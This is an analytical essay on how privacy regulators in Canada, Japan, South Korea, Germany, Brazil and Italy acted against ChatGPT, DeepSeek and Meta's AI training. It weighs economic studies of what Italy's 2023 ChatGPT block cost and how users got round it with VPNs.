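The commissioners concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial law in the way it first trained ChatGPT. It had gathered far more personal information than it should have, possibly including people's health conditions and political views and information about children. It had no valid consent, and many users did not know that the company trained its models on their conversations. It also gave people too little warning about false answers, lacked an effective way for everyone to see, correct or delete their data, and released the product before it had dealt with privacy risks it knew about. These findings largely overlap with the four that the Garante had asserted, in four sentences, in 2023. The Canadian commissioners took three years to establish theirs.

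The offices disagreed about the remedy because they apply different laws. The federal commissioner declared the complaint well founded and "conditionally resolved", meaning that the changes OpenAI had made and promised would reduce the remaining risk enough. British Columbia and Alberta called it unresolved because, in their view, models built on scraped data breach their provinces' consent rules whatever filters OpenAI adds. Québec accepted the promised measures on some issues but left consent unresolved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* describes these results and OpenAI's response.

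By then OpenAI had retired the early models that the commissioners had investigated. For newer ones it had introduced:

- a filter that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal information in scraped and licensed training text;
- a way to process correction requests by having ChatGPT look up current information about the person on the web;
- a block on specific personal details about public figures in answers;
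- formal rules on how long it keeps data.

OpenAI also promised that within three months it would warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them. Within six months, by November 2026, it would test protections for the children of public figures and make exported data easier to understand. It must report to the commissioners every quarter until it has met all the commitments.

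The filter is the most valuable of these changes because it acts on the training data, which the Italian conditions of April 2023 barely addressed. It is hard to tell how much the investigation contributed to these changes, since OpenAI had commercial reasons to add web search and its competitors added it too. The investigation produced a much fuller account of how OpenAI handled data than the Garante had when it acted, but for most of those three years Canadians had no new protection that they could attribute to their own regulators.

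### Japan's warning and South Korea's fine

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued a warning to OpenAI at the start of June 2023. It told the company not to collect sensitive data, such as medical histories, without consent. OpenAI was to try to keep such data out of what it gathered for training, reduce any that was collected anyway, and remove or anonymise the rest before training began. The commission also wanted OpenAI to explain in Japanese why it used people's data. It imposed no penalty but reserved the right to act if new concerns arose. OpenAI was still working to meet the Garante's conditions when it received the warning. The measures in it resemble the safeguards that the EDPB's task force suggested a year later. Japan published no account of what OpenAI changed in response, so the warning's effect is unknown.

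South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) dealt only with the bug of 20 March 2023 that exposed some paying subscribers' details. It counted 687 affected people in South Korea. In July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for failing to report the breach within 24 hours, and recommended steps to prevent another. The fine was trivial for OpenAI, but the PIPC settled the matter in four months, while the Garante took twenty months to decide on the same breach.

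### DeepSeek: questions, warnings and app stores

When DeepSeek suddenly became popular in January 2025, regulators again had to choose how to respond, this time to a company with less reason to fear them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek in the last days of January to ask how it processed the data of people in Ireland. It is unclear what answer the commission received. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned the public in early February. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told users to be careful because a document they uploaded, such as a CV, could end up on a server in China along with other people's data. The authority also announced an investigation. A public warning can reach people on the day a service becomes popular, sooner than any inquiry can, but it doesn't require the company to do anything. Later that month, the EDPB widened the ChatGPT task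 force to cover enforcement against AI in general.

#### South Korea

The PIPC sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian order. DeepSeek cooperated more than it had in Italy. It appointed a local representative, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the PIPC's recommendation to withdraw its app while it made improvements. From 15 February, nobody could download the app from South Korean app stores. People who already had it could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so the PIPC advised users not to enter personal information.

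In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent and without mentioning this in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this to improve the service. The PIPC considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped it on 10 April. The regulator told the company to delete the prompts it had already transferred. During the inquiry DeepSeek also let users refuse training on their prompts and added an age check. The app returned on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

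This was a better result than Italy's. In both countries the app was gone from the stores but the website stayed available, yet DeepSeek explained and changed its data flows only in South Korea. One likely reason is that the PIPC gave DeepSeek a way to restore its app and the Garante's order did not. Another is that DeepSeek wanted the Korean market and was willing to talk. The Garante could not have created that willingness by drafting its order differently. These two cases alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

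#### Berlin

The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to get DeepSeek removed from app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to withdraw its apps from Germany, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. The company did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone can use that article to report illegal material, and the platform must then review the report and decide what to do.

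Her legal argument about China was more specific than the Garante's. Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the EU only if the EU has recognised the other country's protection as adequate, which it has not done for China, or if the company provides appropriate safeguards. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) argued that DeepSeek had not shown equivalent protection, that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users have no effective legal remedy there. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not enforce the fine in China, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore (2025).

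The notice failed. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August Google had replied that it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered. By the end of 2025, both companies had refused to remove it. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announces a complaint through the platforms' internal procedure and mentions out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible further step. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

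Critics objected to the method even before it failed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should judge complicated data protection disputes, and warns that an app could become illegal in one EU country but remain acceptable in another because of a non-binding notice. The objection is sound, and it also explains why the tool is weak. Kamp needed the app stores because DeepSeek was out of reach, but a notice left the final decision to companies that had little to gain from removing a popular app.

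### Brazil: a stop to training

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, stopped Meta from training AI on people's data. The order did not prohibit any chatbot, though it is sometimes grouped with the Italian blocks. Meta had changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June it could train its models on its users' public posts. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* records that on 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend this immediately or be fined 50,000 reais a day. That is about $8,800 a day, or a little over $3 million a year, which is too little to matter to a company of Meta's size. The ANPD's authority and the threat of further measures must have counted for more.

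*Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, sets out the ANPD's reasons. Brazilian law, like the GDPR, lets companies process personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, but not if the data is sensitive. Photos and posts can reveal religion, politics or sexuality, so the ANPD doubted that Meta could rely on this ground. Even for other data, people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. Meta had notified Europeans of the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find it in the company's online privacy centre, where it took eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta had also failed to show how training on children's data could be in the children's best interest, which Brazilian law requires.

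The consumer institute IDEC had urged the ANPD to intervene. A column in the legal publication Migalhas praised ANPD director Miriam Wimmer's opinion, the basis for the board's order, as a model. Meta called the decision a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians, according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but the board refused on 10 July because the company had described improvements without saying when it would make them. The board did give Meta five more working days to prove that it had stopped.

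Meta then withdrew generative AI features that were already available in Brazil, including a tool for making WhatsApp stickers. According to Notebookcheck, Meta told reporters it would do this while it answered the ANPD's questions. The ANPD had not demanded the withdrawal, and existing features can run on a model that no longer learns from Brazilian posts. Meta may have been legally cautious, or it may have wanted to show Brazilians what they could lose through regulation. It is not clear from Meta's public statements which.

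On 30 August, after 59 days, the ANPD lifted the suspension for adults but kept the ban on using the data of under-18s. Meta had agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, and to give users and non-users a form that took fewer clicks. It had also agreed to replace identifying details with pseudonyms before training and to guard against attempts to recover them. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* also lists clearer banners and a revised privacy notice. When Reuters asked the following week whether the AI tools would return, Meta did not say, according to the text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*.

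The ANPD left the hardest question, whether legitimate interest can justify such training at all, to its continuing inspection. It also did not explain what would happen to any posts Meta had already used, or how Meta would reliably keep minors' data out. Still, it secured notice and a usable right to refuse before most of the training took place, when refusing could still affect what Meta used, whereas the Garante's conditions came after OpenAI had trained its models.

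Meta had the same plans for Europe, where regulators obtained a pause without an order. In June 2024 it suspended them in the EU after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and in the UK at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Meta resumed in the UK about three months later, after making it simpler to object and giving people more time to do so, though the ICO (2024) stressed that it had not approved the training. In the EU, Meta did not start until May 2025. An informal request kept Europeans' posts out of training for far longer than the formal order did for Brazilians', presumably because Meta knew that the Irish authority could impose far larger fines.

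The table gives one case for each tool, including Italy's limitation order for comparison.

| Tool | Case | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Japan and OpenAI, 2023 | No deadline | Told OpenAI to keep sensitive data out of training; effect unknown |
| Inquiry | Canada and OpenAI, 2023–26 | 37 months | OpenAI filtered training data and promised further changes; three provinces still object on consent |
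| Fine | South Korea and OpenAI, 2023 | 4 months after the breach | 3.6 million won; ChatGPT stayed available |
| App-store removal | South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | About 10 weeks | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine and let users refuse training |
| Stop to training | Brazil and Meta, 2024 | 59 days | Meta notified users and simplified refusal; minors' data stayed off limits |
| Full limitation order | Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | 4 weeks | OpenAI added notices, objection forms and an age gate |

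## Did the blocks do more good than harm?

The 2023 ChatGPT block probably did more good than harm. Economists have studied its costs closely, because it cut off one country overnight while its neighbours kept their access, and the costs they found were mostly small and brief. Nobody has measured its effect on privacy, but the changes OpenAI made to get the block lifted outlasted those four weeks and reached users outside Italy. The DeepSeek order, which left the website open, is harder to defend on its results.

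### The case for acting early

On 30 March 2023, the day of the Italian order, BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT, but did not ask them to block it. BEUC was worried that people were already using the chatbot while the EU's AI Act was still years from taking effect.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has focused on false statements about people. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer combined true details about his family and home town with a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons. ChatGPT had since begun searching the web and no longer repeated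 the claim, but noyb argued that it could still be in the model. The group asked for the data to be corrected or deleted and for OpenAI to be fined. Both complaints came after OpenAI had satisfied the Garante and returned to Italy, which is evidence that the block did not solve the accuracy problem.

The most direct request for a block is Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code*, which the international consumer group and its Italian member, Altroconsumo, sent to the Garante on 28 January 2025. After reading DeepSeek's privacy policy, they alleged six failings, four of which concern matters that the Garante's order also covers. The other two were that the policy did not explain whether training involved profiling, and that it described no age checks even though DeepSeek said the service was not for under-18s. The groups asked for an urgent temporary restriction, along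 with warnings or reprimands. The Garante issued its order two days later.

The two groups made a better argument about storage in China than the Garante did. Euroconsumers argued that the transfer itself was unlawful because DeepSeek mentioned no safeguards for it. The Berlin commissioner used much the same reasoning five months later. A privacy policy can only show what a company discloses, but the suspicion was reasonable, because South Korea's regulator went on to find undisclosed transfers of users' data.

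All three campaigns rest on the argument that data rights mean little if a service can grow first and comply later. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months. By the time Canada's privacy commissioners reported on it, OpenAI had retired the models they investigated. A company can treat a fine that arrives years later as a cost of doing business, whereas a block takes away its customers until it complies. However, even an early block comes too late to protect data already used in training.

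### The case against

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, was the block's most prominent critic. He told Reuters that ChatGPT was "a work tool that many young people, many companies, many start-ups were using" (quoted in Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). He said he hoped they could use it again soon, because Italy would otherwise fall behind every other European country.

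Industry commentators made a similar complaint in ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*, saying that the block hindered innovation and distracted from legitimate concerns about AI and privacy. An academic paper, *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, argues that the regulators failed to account for how generative AI differs from other technology. That criticism applies more to the Garante's demand that OpenAI correct false data than to its demands for an age gate and a privacy notice, which any online service can meet.

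The economist Jeremy Bertomeu objected to the procedure. "No one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT", he told Washington University in St. Louis, where he teaches, adding that it had consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. He thought regulators should always weigh costs against benefits and seek public input first. This is a reasonable standard for making new rules, but the Garante was enforcing an existing law, and the GDPR forbids data protection authorities from taking instructions from politicians. His point about the people affected is stronger, because an authority can hardly judge whether a block is proportionate without some idea of who uses the service and for what, and the 2023 order contains no information about either.

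Ordinary users mostly opposed the block, at least on X. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, collected 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT from the weeks around the block. Software classed 34% of posts as negative in the week before the block, 61% during it and 36% in the week after. The researchers then read a random 750 posts and found 152 that gave an argument about the decision, 100 against it and 52 for it. Opponents called it authoritarian, feared that Italy would lag behind, or thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. But the most common single argument, made in 28 posts, supported the block on grounds of privacy and security. People who post on X about technology are not typical Italians, and a negative tone may be aimed at OpenAI rather than the Garante, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion.

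### Did Italian programmers' output halve?

The best-known figure on the block is a 50% fall in the output of Italian software developers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported it three weeks after the order. The paper used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France.

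They used difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. They calculated the change in Italy's activity from the Monday and Tuesday before the block to the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in the other two countries. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally, such as the time of year.

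The 50% refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day, 2.4% of the users in the sample published one. After the block, the share in Italy fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, which is half of 2.4%. This held only for users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and only for two working days. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

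Releases are a small and erratic part of programming work. For the same users over the same two days, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in total activity or in two broader measures of output. The estimate for releases is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.005, so the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Of the 16 estimates of the block's effect in the main results, which cover four measures, two groups of users and two periods, only this one reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the block had no effect, about one estimate in 20 would still reach that threshold by chance. The abstract's statement that "output" fell by around 50% therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

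A year later, the same two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant effect on overall output. But the daily probability that a user closed an "issue" (a bug report or to-do item attached to a project) fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

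Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The activity result is statistically weak on most measures, but the result for accepted changes is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers they could not recognise, and cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. They also concede that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. They have replaced their earlier 50% figure with a result that points partly in the opposite direction.

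### Why a larger study disagrees

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the same natural experiment and found a clear loss. The designs differ in several ways.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
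| Measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of code changes, proposed changes and new projects per week |
| Inexperienced users | Accounts opened since 2017, about half the sample | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Overall effect | No significant change | 6.4% fall |
| Effect on inexperienced users | About 10% more likely to be active in the first two days | 15.2% fall |

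The earlier study's short window cannot be the main reason its results differ from those of Bonabi and colleagues. They point to the window because software projects run in cycles of weeks, but when they restricted their own analysis to the first week of the block, output was already down by 8.7%.

How each study measures output may explain more of the difference in their results. A programmer who saves two code changes in a day instead of ten still counts as active in the 2024 study, while the larger study records the drop. This isn't a full explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and report that the pattern held.

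For developers as a whole, both results are roughly compatible with a small loss. The 2024 study's margin of error allows a fall of up to about 4%, and the larger study's allows one as small as 2%, although the two studies measure different things. For inexperienced users the ranges do not overlap, and part of the reason may be that the two teams define inexperience differently. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 is inexperienced in one study and probably intermediate in the other. Both studies also use the age of an account as a stand-in for skill, although a veteran programmer can open a new account.

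Holidays are another possible cause. In the larger study, the fall is concentrated in the first and last weeks of the block, with little change in between. The last week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy. It fell on a Tuesday in 2023, so many Italians would have taken the Monday off as well. The study adjusted for official working days, which would not capture that extra day of leave. The extra leave might explain some of the fall in the last week, but not the fall in the first.

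Bonabi and colleagues also report that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, a result of borderline statistical significance. After ChatGPT returned, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than before the block. The researchers credit renewed access, but the same users also had ChatGPT before the block, so something else must have contributed. The 15.2% fall among novices, who had still not fully recovered four weeks after the service came back, deserves the most attention because, if it is right, the block hurt the least experienced users.

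### Share prices and analysts

The largest estimate of economic harm comes from investors' reactions. In their 2023 draft, Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian companies by industry, size and profitability with 228 elsewhere in the EU and the UK. They treated information companies and professional, scientific and technical firms as the most exposed to generative AI. Shares in these Italian firms lagged those of their matches by about 9% over the four weeks. Newer and smaller firms also did worse, by about 7%. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

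A loss of 9% of a company's value is implausibly large for a month without one software tool. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors feared lasting regulation, and note that the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. That is possible, but the lack of recovery may equally mean that something else caused the fall. The calculation also weights companies by market value, so bad news at a few large ones could have moved the result. The researchers ruled out only one alternative explanation, by checking that exposed firms had not reacted in the same way to earlier bad news for Italy, when its credit outlook was lowered in August 2022.

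The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on financial analysts. Its abstract does not mention the 9%, so that figure is best treated as a draft result. The design here is more convincing because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same company. Both groups receive the same company news, but only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT. They issued fewer earnings forecasts, and the drop was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which buyers and sellers were willing to trade widened, which usually means that investors are less sure what a share is worth. These harms were real but modest, and they fell on a group that had adopted ChatGPT within months of its launch.

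### How people got round the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet address, so people could still use ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day of the block, Google's relative index of searches for VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from trends in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found a VPN. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% that week.

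None of this measures how many people actually reached ChatGPT. In a sample of 750 posts on X, Bolici and colleagues found 14 whose writers said they were using a VPN and 17 that explained how to use one. Many employers forbid VPNs on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so the block probably affected offices more than homes. If so, it affected the business users Salvini was worried about more than teenagers with their own phones, whom the Garante wanted to protect.

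Getting around the block may also have harmed privacy directly. "Free VPN" and its Italian equivalent were among the fastest-rising searches linked to ChatGPT. A VPN company can see which sites its customers visit, and some free services make money from that information. Bolici and colleagues raise this risk, but nobody has measured how many Italians were exposed to it.

They conclude that such bans are likely to be ineffective, but that depends on the purpose. If the Garante wanted to keep Italians' conversations away from OpenAI for a month, the block failed whenever someone used a VPN to reach ChatGPT. If it wanted to make OpenAI change its service, VPN users hardly mattered, because the company still could not serve Italy openly and had a strong reason to negotiate. The block achieved this second aim. The DeepSeek order gave the Garante no such leverage, because the company denied being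 in the Italian market. The order's value therefore depended on keeping people away from DeepSeek, and it fell short because people could still reach the service without a VPN.

### What the studies leave out

All this research measures what people lost. Even *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025), which studies shoppers rather than programmers or investors, uses the block to test how access to AI affects the number of reviews they write. None of the studies counts how many people used OpenAI's objection form, how many children the age gate turned away, or how many conversations stayed out of training because users could refuse. A fair comparison would also require knowing what OpenAI would have done under a deadline without a block. OpenAI cooperated quickly once it had lost the Italian market, but it might have agreed to some of the same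 changes anyway.

The estimates are also a poor guide to the harm a block would do today. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and many of its users were still experimenting. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool that completes code as programmers type, stayed available in Italy throughout. Chatbots now do much longer stretches of work, and companies have built them into their own products, so a sudden order against a leading service could disrupt far more work than it did then. But users also have many more alternatives, and blocking one chatbot might cause them little more than the inconvenience of switching. That is probably all most Italians would have faced if the DeepSeek order had worked.
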